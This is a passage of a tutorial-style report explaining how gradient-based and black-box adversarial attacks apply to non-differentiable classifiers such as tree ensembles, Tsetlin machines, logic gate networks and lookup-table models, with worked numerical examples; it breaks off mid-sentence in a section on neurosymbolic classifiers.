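# Black-Box and White-Box Adversarial Attacks for Evaluating Non-Standard Classifiers

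## Classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as an email filter that files messages as spam or legitimate. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers run these attacks largely to measure how robust a classifier is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts work on spam filters from 2004 among the early instances. It reports that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks by following the gradient. The gradient is the list of derivatives that gives how fast a score rises or falls as each number in the input changes. Most of the best-known attacks still work this way. The method suits neural networks, which engineers train with the same calculus,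 but it works badly or not at all on many other classifiers.

### Scores, labels and boundaries

An input x is a list of numbers, its features: the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or the age and income of a loan applicant. Most classifiers turn these into a score for each class, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, often scaled to add up to one so that people can read them as probabilities. The predicted label f(x) is the class with the highest score. To track how close an altered input x′ is to changing the label, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the margin

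S(x′) = max F_c(x′) over all classes c other than c\*, minus F_c\*(x′)

where c\* is the label of the original input. The margin is negative while the original label still wins and positive once some other class has overtaken it.

The decision boundary is the set of points in the input space where the label switches. In a neural network the scores vary continuously, so the boundary lies where S equals zero. But a piecewise-constant classifier's scores are constant within regions and jump between them. S can then go from −0.2 to 0.3 without being zero, and the boundary is where that jump happens.

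An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ that is close to x but that the classifier gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t for a class t the attacker chose in advance. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when there are only two classes.

A "wrong" answer can be one that differs from the true class or one that differs from the classifier's answer for the original input. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that these two definitions agree in the usual experiment, where evaluators attack only inputs the classifier first labelled correctly and assume the change is too small to alter the true class.

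### Measuring the size of a change

"Close" needs a unit, and the literature uses four. For p = 1 or 2 the size of a change δ is

‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

so L1 adds up the absolute changes and L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. L0 counts how many features changed at all, by whatever amount. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double its L0 size, but everyone calls it one.) Take an input with four features and two ways of changing it:

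| Change δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The upper change is smaller by L0 and larger by L1, L2 and L∞. In images, an L0 limit permits strong changes to a few pixels, an L∞ limit permits slight changes to all of them, and L1 and L2 limits permit a mixture (Kotyan and Vargas, 2022, *Adversarial robustness assessment*).

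The same norm can be measured in different ways. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a colour pixel once under L0 even if all three of its colour values change, and they measure on a scale from 0 to 1, while other work uses 0 to 255.

Most of these distinctions disappear when features are yes/no, as they are in many rule-based models. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that on such data L1 and L2 reduce to L0, while the L∞ size of any change is 1. This leaves only the number of flipped features to measure. For instance, an attack in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) has an L1 limit of 1, which allows one flip per input on its yes/no data.

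With a norm in hand, the distance from an input to the nearest mistake is

r\* = min ‖δ‖_p such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

and the change that attains it is the minimal adversarial perturbation. For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show that under L2 it is the perpendicular distance to the boundary, the absolute score divided by the length of the weight vector. If the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and the input is (1, 1), the score is 5, the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, and r\* is 1. The change is (−0.6, −0.8), plus a hair more to get across.

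The formula for r\* uses labels and a norm but no derivatives, so it applies to a set of rules as well as to a neural network. If a model consists of one test, "x₁ is below 0.5", and the input has x₁ = 0.48, then r\* is 0.02 under L1, L2 or L∞. Finding r\* for a realistic model is much harder. Most attacks find a change that alters the label, but the size of that change is only an upper bound on r\*. An exact attack uses a solver to find the minimum or to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given limit.

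### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Most published comparisons report one of two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly both unaltered and under every change up to a limit ε, which means the correctly labelled inputs whose r\* is greater than ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The limit was the customary one for CIFAR-10, an L∞ size of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

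Nobody can try every change within the limit, so evaluators run strong attacks and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues explain that this gives an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed on some of those inputs. An attack-based figure can therefore only err by overstating robustness, as it does when the attack is weak or unsuitable. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that these are often far below the true figure.

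Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a misclassification. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test inputs right, and an attack then makes it misclassify 60 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 30%, and the attack success rate is 60 of 90, or about 67%. An evaluator who also attacked the ten inputs that were already misclassified, and counted them as successes, would report 70 of 100, or 70%. Kotyan and Vargas use the term "adversarial accuracy" for a measure that counts the attack's successes, so a lower figure means the classifier is more robust.

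### Classifiers other than neural networks

In this report, a non-standard classifier is any classifier other than an ordinary neural network that is differentiable from end to end, which includes several families.

A decision tree passes an input through a series of tests, each usually comparing one feature with a threshold, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score.

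A random forest combines many such trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data, by averaging their outputs or taking a vote. Averaging makes the jumps in the score smaller and more numerous, but the score still changes in steps.

Boosted trees are fitted one after another, each to correct the errors of the sum of the trees before it. To classify an input, the model adds up one leaf value per tree and, with two classes, compares the total with a threshold, usually zero. *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes that XGBoost, a popular implementation, uses gradients, but the trained model has no continuous gradient with respect to its input.

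Logic-based classifiers use explicit rules or Boolean formulas. The simplest is the rule list, a chain of rules of the form "if this, then that class, otherwise go on". It is equivalent to a decision tree that branches on one side only. Tsetlin machines learn many AND-combinations of yes/no features, each of which votes for or against a class. Logic gate networks stack layers of gates such as AND and OR.

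Evolved classifiers come from an algorithm modelled on natural selection, which keeps a population of candidate models, varies them at random and retains those that classify best. In genetic programming, the candidates are formulas or small programs. Other researchers evolve the weights or layout of a neural network, which may then have an ordinary gradient. Knowing that a classifier was evolved is therefore not enough to determine what an attacker can do with it.

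Hybrid classifiers combine different kinds of components. For example, a neural network might turn a photograph into a few dozen features, and a random forest or a set of rules might then classify the photograph from those features. One component can therefore be differentiable even though the whole classifier is not.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole trained model, including its structure and parameters. NIST's definition also includes the training data, and NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and the kind of output available matters a good deal.

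A score-based attack uses class probabilities or other numerical scores. Commercial services often return only the top few scores, which Suya and colleagues treat as a separate, intermediate level of access. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, such as the "match" or "no match" returned by a face-recognition system.

Attackers with the least access cannot query the target before they attack. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author with no way to query the victim's detector. Such an attacker usually computes an adversarial example on another model and hopes that it also fools the target. This is called a transfer attack. The other model is often a substitute model, a differentiable model trained to imitate the target. A transfer attack can also query the target to label the substitute's training data. Chen and colleagues treat transfer attacks as a type of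 decision-based attack, while *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box methods, puts them in a separate class.

At the upper levels of access, each level includes what the one below it provides. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) lists what each type of attack requires, and its white-box attacker has the trained parameters, the scores and the labels. Anyone with the full model can therefore also run any query attack, without the query budget (the cap on calls to the classifier) that a paid or rate-limited service would impose. Most people who evaluate classifiers have this access, since they built or downloaded the model themselves. They usually choose a black-box attack because it needs the same thing from every model, an output for an input, rather than because they lack access.

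### How the attack searches

Attackers with the same level of access can search for the change in different ways. Suya and colleagues, who surveyed 164 black-box attacks, classify them by search strategy and, separately, by what the attacker knows. A gradient-based attack follows the exact derivative of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. A gradient-estimating attack uses the answers to queries to approximate a derivative or a direction relative to the boundary. A direct search attack tries changes and keeps the better ones. The table shows each combination of strategy and access level, with an example where one exists.

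| Access to the target | Exact gradient | Estimated gradient | No gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (white-box) | Fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, if the model is differentiable | Any query attack from the rows below | Solver-based exact attack on tree ensembles |
| Scores | Only on a substitute model | ZOO | Square Attack |
| Labels | Only on a substitute model | HopSkipJumpAttack | Boundary Attack |
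| No queries | Only on a substitute model | Impossible | Rare; one method alters the frequencies in an image |

Common usage leaves out the top right cell. Kantchelian and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of a forest or a set of boosted trees. The attack writes the trees out as constraints for a solver, which then finds the minimal adversarial perturbation without taking any derivatives of the score. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this the strongest white-box adversary against such models. An attacker can therefore have white-box access, including every threshold of every tree, without having a gradient to follow.

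Much of the literature nevertheless uses "white-box" to mean "gradient-based", which leads to some odd statements. Mahmood and colleagues warn that a defence can withstand white-box attacks and still fall to black-box ones. They are referring to gradient masking, where gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby, and the warning is correct for gradient-based attacks. It cannot be correct as a claim about access, because a white-box attacker could also run the black-box attack.

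Kotyan and Vargas's statement of the problem contains the same ambiguity. They write that most recent attacks and defences are white-box, and that in general such methods cannot assess hybrids, non-standard neural networks and other classifiers. They want to compare neural networks with quite different approaches, including logic hybrids and evolutionary hybrids (neither of which they define), so they turn to black-box attacks that use no gradient. Their claim holds for gradient attacks. The solver attack on trees shows that it is too strong for all white-box methods, but much of it still holds with the qualifier "in general". Constraints written for sums of trees do not carry over to an evolved program or to a network with rules on top, and someone would have to work out a new encoding for each.

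Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, find that robustness research is still overwhelmingly about neural networks, even though security teams widely use random forests and boosted trees. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, barred models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero. Croce and colleagues argued that the attacks that can still be used on such models perform worse than gradient attacks, and that no standard evaluation worked reliably across these models. They promised to lift the rule if such an evaluation appeared.

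## What a gradient attack computes, and why step functions stop it

A gradient attack holds a network's weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss L, whereas training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower L. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. This loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

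### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes a single move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign() maps each derivative to +1, −1 or 0. Every feature with a non-zero derivative therefore moves by exactly ε, so the change stays within an L∞ limit of ε.

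The sign comes from a straight-line approximation of the loss. Near x, the loss is roughly L(x) plus the sum of each feature's derivative times the change in that feature. If every feature may move by up to ε in either direction, this approximation is largest when each feature moves the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, however small the derivative is.

Take a logistic classifier with two features. Its score is z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and the probability of class A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The input is (0.7, 0.6), its true class is A, and ε is 0.15.

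1. The score is 1.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3, so p = 0.574 and the classifier correctly answers A. The loss is 0.554.
2. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − 1 = −0.426. Multiplying by the weights 2 and −1 gives ∇ₓL = (−0.851, 0.426).
3. The signs are (−1, +1), so x′ = (0.7 − 0.15, 0.6 + 0.15) = (0.55, 0.75).
4. The new score is 1.1 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.15, so p = 0.463 and the answer is now B. The loss has risen to 0.771.

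FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so no other change within the limit would lower the score more. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. That sum tends to grow with the number of features, so many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

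Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. The attack does work, but later evidence casts doubt on their explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear networks and found that an input and its FGSM example generally lie on different linear pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The gradient at x is therefore an unreliable guide to the loss at distance ε, even when following it produces an error.

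### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)) )

The step size α is usually well below ε. The projection Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit, this means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value.

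With α = 0.05, PGD moves the logistic example through (0.65, 0.65) and (0.60, 0.70) to (0.55, 0.75). A fourth step would reach (0.50, 0.80), but the projection returns it to (0.55, 0.75). PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because, as *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains, the step direction never changes on a linear model. On a curved model, it can change at every step.

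In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the limit and often restart it from others. They trained a network to resist attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then attacked it with a limit of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

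"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images produced tightly clustered final losses. On that basis, it conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture helps explain why PGD became a standard test, but it covers only attacks that use gradients, so it gives no reason to think that a model whose gradient is zero is robust.

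PGD can also fail because its steps are too small. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network that detects phishing links and averaged its accuracy over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.30. The average was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD, so PGD looked weaker even though it is the stronger attack. They attributed this to PGD's step size. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, even when the limit was higher.

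### What both attacks need

FGSM and PGD rely on the same four conditions:

- The features take real values, so that a small step from one valid input leads to another.
- The loss has a derivative with respect to those features.
- The derivative is not zero.
- The derivative points towards an error, at least roughly, over the length of a step.

White-box access guarantees none of these.

### How one step function blocks the chain

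A network is a chain of simple functions, and the chain rule gives the derivative of the whole as a product of the derivatives of the links. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, whose gradient attack dates from 2013, write this out for a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit k computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, to give δ_k. The network then adds up the δ_k with weights w_k and applies another sigmoid to get its output g. The derivative with respect to feature i is

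∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σ_k w_k · δ_k(1 − δ_k) · v_ki

where v_ki is the weight from feature i to unit k. The factors g(1 − g) and δ_k(1 − δ_k) are the slopes of the two sigmoids.

If each hidden unit instead uses a step function, it outputs 1 when its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The step's slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, so every δ_k(1 − δ_k) becomes 0, and so does the derivative, whatever the other factors are. For example, in a chain with a single path, weights of 3 and 2 around a sigmoid with slope 0.235 give a derivative of 3 × 0.235 × 2 = 1.41. Replacing the sigmoid with a step gives 3 × 0 × 2 = 0.

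A step function blocks the gradient only along paths that pass through it. If some features also reach the output by a smooth path, a gradient attack can still compute the derivative along that path, but this derivative omits the effect of the blocked paths.

This problem led researchers in the 1980s to replace hard-threshold neurons with sigmoids, according to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013). It also affects FGSM, which contains the step function sign(). Goodfellow and colleagues point out that when a network is trained on FGSM examples, gradients cannot account for how the attack would change with the network's weights, because the derivative of sign() is zero or undefined everywhere.

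### A classifier made of three steps

The smallest useful example has two features and three thresholds:

g(x) = 0.6·[x₁ > 0.50] + 0.5·[x₂ > 0.30] + 0.4·[x₁ > 0.70] − 0.8

A bracket equals 1 if the test inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The class is positive when g is above zero and negative when it is below. This is a boosted-tree model in miniature, with three trees of one test each and a constant. Its score takes only six values:

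| | x₁ ≤ 0.50 | 0.50 < x₁ ≤ 0.70 | x₁ > 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ > 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.30 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Real ensembles have the same structure with far more cells. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes each cell as a box containing the inputs that reach one particular leaf in every tree. Three trees with two leaves each give eight combinations of leaves, but two of them would need x₁ to be both above 0.70 and at most 0.50, so only six boxes exist.

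At the input (0.45, 0.45), only the test on x₂ is true, so g = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and the class is negative. Changing x₁ or x₂ slightly does not change the result of any of the three tests, so both partial derivatives of g are exactly zero.

To run FGSM, we convert the score g to a probability with the logistic function and use the cross-entropy loss for the negative class, ln(1 + e^g). The derivative of this loss with respect to g is 0.426, so changing the score would change the loss. But the chain rule multiplies 0.426 by the gradient of g with respect to the input, which is (0, 0). The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the starting point, (0.45, 0.45), for any ε. PGD started from the same point also stays there, however many steps it runs.

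Yet raising x₁ by slightly more than 0.05 makes the first test true. The score jumps to +0.3 and the class changes. An evaluator who ran only FGSM with ε = 0.1 would count this input as robust, when a change of little more than half that size defeats the classifier. (Estimating the slope from two queries does not help either if they are too close together.)

With a random start, PGD can succeed by chance even though the gradient contributes nothing. With ε = 0.1, it draws x₁ uniformly from between 0.35 and 0.55, so one start in four lands above 0.50 and has already changed the class. Ten restarts would succeed about 94% of the time. Random guessing becomes much less effective when an error depends on many features. If an error required 20 features each to land in the top quarter of its range, the chance per start would be about one in a trillion.

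### Four ways for the gradient to fail

Strictly, a tree ensemble lacks a gradient only at its thresholds, though papers often say that it has none, as Zhang and colleagues do. At x₁ = 0.50 in the example, a tiny increase h raises the score by 0.6, while a tiny decrease changes nothing. The ratio 0.6/h grows without limit as h shrinks, so there is no derivative at that point. An attack seldom lands exactly on a threshold, but g changes only at thresholds, so the derivative is missing in the only places where it could have provided information about the class.

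Jumps hinder a gradient attack more than kinks do. Many networks use the rectifier max(0, z), which has no derivative at z = 0 but has a slope of 1 just above it. PGD works on such networks, including those of Mądry and colleagues. People usually explain this by saying that inputs hardly ever hit a kink. In *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) show that this explanation can fail, because if one function in a network always outputs 1/2 and the next has its kink at 1/2, every input hits the kink. They then prove that, for nearly all functions used in deep learning, differentiation software computes the true derivative at almost every input.

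Away from the thresholds, the derivative is zero. This is the main obstacle to gradient attacks on trees, and it is easy to miss. Step functions also satisfy the conditions of the proof by Lee and colleagues, so software that returns a zero derivative for a step function is working correctly and may give no warning.

A derivative can also be too small to use without being exactly zero. In the formula above, an output of g = 0.9999 makes the factor g(1 − g) about 0.0001. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files and found that neural networks seemed much more robust than support vector machines. They attributed this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the attack stopped after a few steps or never started. When they added a term that pulled the input towards known legitimate files, the attack had a direction to follow again and succeeded more often. The networks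 were already vulnerable, but their flat scores had concealed it, a case of gradient masking.

Discrete inputs cause a different problem because they cannot change by infinitesimal amounts. A file either contains a script or does not, and a keyword cannot appear 3.01 times. A formula may still have a derivative at such a point, but the derivative describes how the formula behaves at inputs that cannot occur. Suppose a score contains the term 4x(1 − x), where x is 0 or 1. The slope at x = 0 is 4, which suggests a large increase, but the term is 0 at both values, so changing x from 0 to 1 leaves it the same.

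How much discrete inputs hinder a gradient attack depends on the spacing of their values. Pixels are discrete, but with 256 levels an attacker can usually round the result and lose little. For coarser features, Biggio and colleagues choose the valid neighbouring input whose change aligns best with the gradient, then check that the objective improves. In their PDF experiment, where the attacker could only add keywords, five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear detector almost every time. A gradient attack can therefore work on discrete inputs if the score extends smoothly between the valid values, which is not the case for a sum of thresholds.

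Finally, a derivative can exist and be large but still give an attack a poor direction. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an image network trained on examples from a one-step attack. Its average gradient was longer than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss was not flat. But the loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient was a poor guide to its value further away. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the similarity between the changes chosen by one-step and multi-step attacks was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack considerably stronger.

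Taking many steps does not always help. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example in which the attacker starts at 0, may move by up to 2 either way, and needs the score of class 2 to overtake that of class 1. At the start, moving right lowers the class 1 score faster than moving left raises the class 2 score. The gradient of the difference therefore leads the attacker to +2, where the classifier is still correct, although an error lies towards −2. The paper's proposed attack follows each score's gradient separately before combining them. Six of the 17 defences examined had this problem, and the attack cut the measured robustness of those six by more than 2% compared with the best single earlier attack.

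### Why trees can be trained without an input derivative

A decision tree can be trained without a usable gradient because training doesn't need the derivative that a gradient attack uses. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual training procedure as a greedy search. At each node, the program tries the available features and thresholds, exactly or approximately, scores how well each split separates the training examples, and keeps the best.

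One common score is Gini impurity, 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, which is 0 for a group with only one class. Suppose four training examples have x₁ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with the first two in class A and the others in class B. Before any split, the impurity is 0.5. A threshold at 0.3 separates one A from a mixed group of three, for a weighted average of 0.33, and a threshold at 0.7 does equally well. A threshold at 0.5 gives two pure groups and an impurity of 0, so the program can choose it just by counting examples and comparing scores.

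Boosted trees use derivatives in training, but with respect to the score. If a training example is positive and its current score is −0.3, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.574 in the score, so raising the score would lower the loss. The training algorithm then searches for splits and leaf values for the next tree that raise the scores of such examples. It never computes how the loss would change if the example's features changed.

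Networks built from step functions are harder to train, because derivatives must pass through the steps to reach the weights. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) explains that engineers get round this with a straight-through estimator. The network uses the real step to compute its answer, but in the backward pass the training program treats the step as if its output equalled its input, which gives it a slope of 1 within a set range. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) calls this an empirically effective heuristic. The slope of 1 is a substitute for the true derivative, which is still zero almost everywhere. Ordinary tree training does not need a substitute, so a finished tree does not come with one that an attacker could use.

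## Which logic-based, evolutionary and hybrid classifiers lack a usable gradient

How a classifier was trained is a poor guide to whether PGD will work on it, so an evaluator has to look at what the finished model computes from its input. Equilibrium propagation, for example, is an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks, yet *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) attacks the resulting models with PGD. Logic gate networks, by contrast, learn by gradient descent, but the deployed version has no gradient.

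Kotyan and Vargas made their claim about hybrids, non-standard networks and other classifiers without examining any logic-based or evolutionary model. They tested seven neural networks, and ran PGD and other gradient attacks on neural networks for comparison. Their claim is right for some families of these classifiers and wrong for others.

### Tsetlin machines

*The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) introduced a classifier of the same name that accepts only true/false (1/0) inputs. It classifies with clauses, each of which is an AND of some inputs or their negations and votes only when all of its conditions hold. Half the clauses vote for an output of 1 and half vote against. The machine subtracts the votes against from the votes for and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more. If there are several outputs, each has its own set of clauses.

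Here is a machine with three inputs and four clauses, first on the input (1, 0, 1) and then on the same input with x₂ flipped:

| Clause | Direction | Vote at (1, 0, 1) | Vote at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND NOT x₂ | for | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ AND x₃ | against | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ AND NOT x₂ | for | 1 | 0 |
| NOT x₁ | against | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | −1 |

The answer changes from 1 to 0, so the minimal adversarial perturbation is a single flip.

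Training involves no derivatives. For each clause and input, two automata determine whether the clause includes the input, its negation or neither. Each automaton is an integer that moves up or down after rewards and penalties. The finished machine has no derivative either, because it is defined at only eight points.

An attacker with white-box access can make one up, though. Replacing AND with multiplication and NOT x with 1 − x turns the total into

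s = x₁(1 − x₂) − x₂x₃ + x₃(1 − x₂) − (1 − x₁)

This formula matches the machine on all eight inputs and is also defined between them. Its gradient at (1, 0, 1) is (2, −3, 1). Flipping x₂ raises it by 1, so the total should change by −3, as the table shows. Flipping x₁ would change the total by −2 and flipping x₃ by −1, and neither is enough, so the gradient correctly indicates which input to flip. Granmo's definition does not allow a clause to contain both an input and its negation, so s is linear in each input taken alone, and the gradient's predictions for single flips are always exact.

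The trick is less helpful when causing an error takes several flips. If a clause has two unmet conditions, the derivative of its product with respect to each is zero, so the gradient does not show that flipping both would add a vote. In effect, the gradient provides the same information as trying each flip on its own, but with only one calculation.

Nobody seems to have published a gradient attack or a query attack on a Tsetlin machine. In *Drop Clause*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2021) tested robustness with corrupted images and altered text, but they did not search for changes that would make the classifier fail, so their results give little idea of the worst case. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (2023) checks robustness with a logic solver.

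### Logic gate networks

A logic gate network consists of layers of two-input gates, each computing one of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits. According to *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), gradient descent cannot train such a network directly because each gate computes a discrete function of its inputs and the choice of gate is also discrete.

Training gets round both. Each gate becomes a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. For instance, AND becomes the product a · b, as *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains. And each position in the network holds a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, which *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) writes as

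o = Σ pᵢ · fᵢ(a, b)

where the weights pᵢ add up to 1. Suppose that a position has weight 0.7 on AND, 0.2 on OR and 0.1 on XOR, and that its inputs are 0.9 and 0.8. The three formulas give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26, so the output is 0.726. Its derivative with respect to a is 0.54. An attacker could run PGD on a network in this form, although the gradient may be weak. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), gradients shrink as they pass through a stack of relaxed gates.

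After training, engineers keep only the gate with the largest weight at each position, here AND, and feed the network true/false inputs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls the two versions "soft" and "discrete". People deploy the discrete version because computers evaluate logic gates extremely quickly. The discrete version has no derivative, for the same reason as a Tsetlin machine, but it does compute a score for each class. Kresse, Yu and colleagues explain in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) that the last layer contains a block of bits for each class, and the network predicts the class with the most ones.

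Images must be converted to bits before logic gates can process them. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) rounds each MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and uses a thermometer encoding for CIFAR-10. A thermometer encoding compares a value with several thresholds and records one bit for each. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a brightness of 0.7 becomes 1110. Both conversions limit attacks, because a small change to a pixel may not change its bits. If the network rounds pixels at 0.5, a completely black pixel must brighten by about 0.5 before its bit changes, so an attack with an L∞ limit of 0.3 cannot change that bit.

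An attacker who has the trained weights can use the soft network as a substitute model to generate adversarial examples, then test them on the discrete network. How well this works depends on how closely the two networks agree. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) shows that picking the largest weight separately for each gate can be a bad choice for the task, even when the soft network is globally optimal, and that a high weight on the chosen gate does not generally guarantee a good choice. Robust accuracy measured on the soft network therefore does not establish the robust accuracy of the discrete network.

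Alternatively, the attacker can keep the chosen gates and replace each with its product formula. This version agrees with the deployed network on every true/false input, but its gradient is less reliable than a Tsetlin machine's. For example, if one gate passes on x, another computes NOT x, and a later gate combines them with AND, the resulting formula is x(1 − x). Its slope at x = 0 is positive, even though flipping x to 1 leaves the output at 0. The attacker therefore has to check each flip chosen from the gradient on the real network.

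### Lookup tables

There is better evidence for WiSARD, a classifier built from lookup tables. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) attacked it in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*. WiSARD converts an image to bits with a thermometer encoding and divides the bits into groups. Each class has a table for each group, with a 1 for every bit pattern that occurred in that group in the class's training images. A class's score is the number of groups whose pattern has a 1 in the class's table for that group.

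This makes WiSARD piecewise-constant in the original pixels, so Coutinho and colleagues conclude that direct gradient attacks do not apply. They describe what an attacker can change by counting the thresholds within reach. For two features with values 0.34 and 0.74, the four thresholds above, and an L∞ limit of 0.07, the first feature can reach only the threshold at 0.4 and the second only the one at 0.8, so at most two bits can change. If no threshold is within reach, no change within the limit can affect the answer. More generally, if at most q groups can change, a class that leads every rival by more than 2q must keep its lead.

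Their main attack on WiSARD changes one pixel at a time, just enough to cross a threshold, and usually keeps changes that reduce the correct class's lead. With an L2 limit of 3 on MNIST, it succeeded on 60.2% of correctly classified images when each pixel had one threshold and on 94.8% when each had six. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

The position of the thresholds can matter even more than their number. BTHOWeN, a relative of WiSARD, places its thresholds close together where the training data are densest. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel cut its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. When Coutinho and colleagues spaced the thresholds evenly and kept everything else the same, accuracy was 94.16% without noise and 94.33% with it.

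### Logic that keeps its gradient

In a neurosymbolic classifier, a neural network interprets the raw input and a program reasons about the result. Whether a gradient exists depends on what the network passes to the program.

Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The network gives the first digit probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the second 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. An ordinary program would take the likeliest digit from each image, 1 and 1, and answer 2. A slight change in the probabilities leaves that answer the same, so the derivative is zero. A probabilistic program instead adds up every way of reaching a total of 2:

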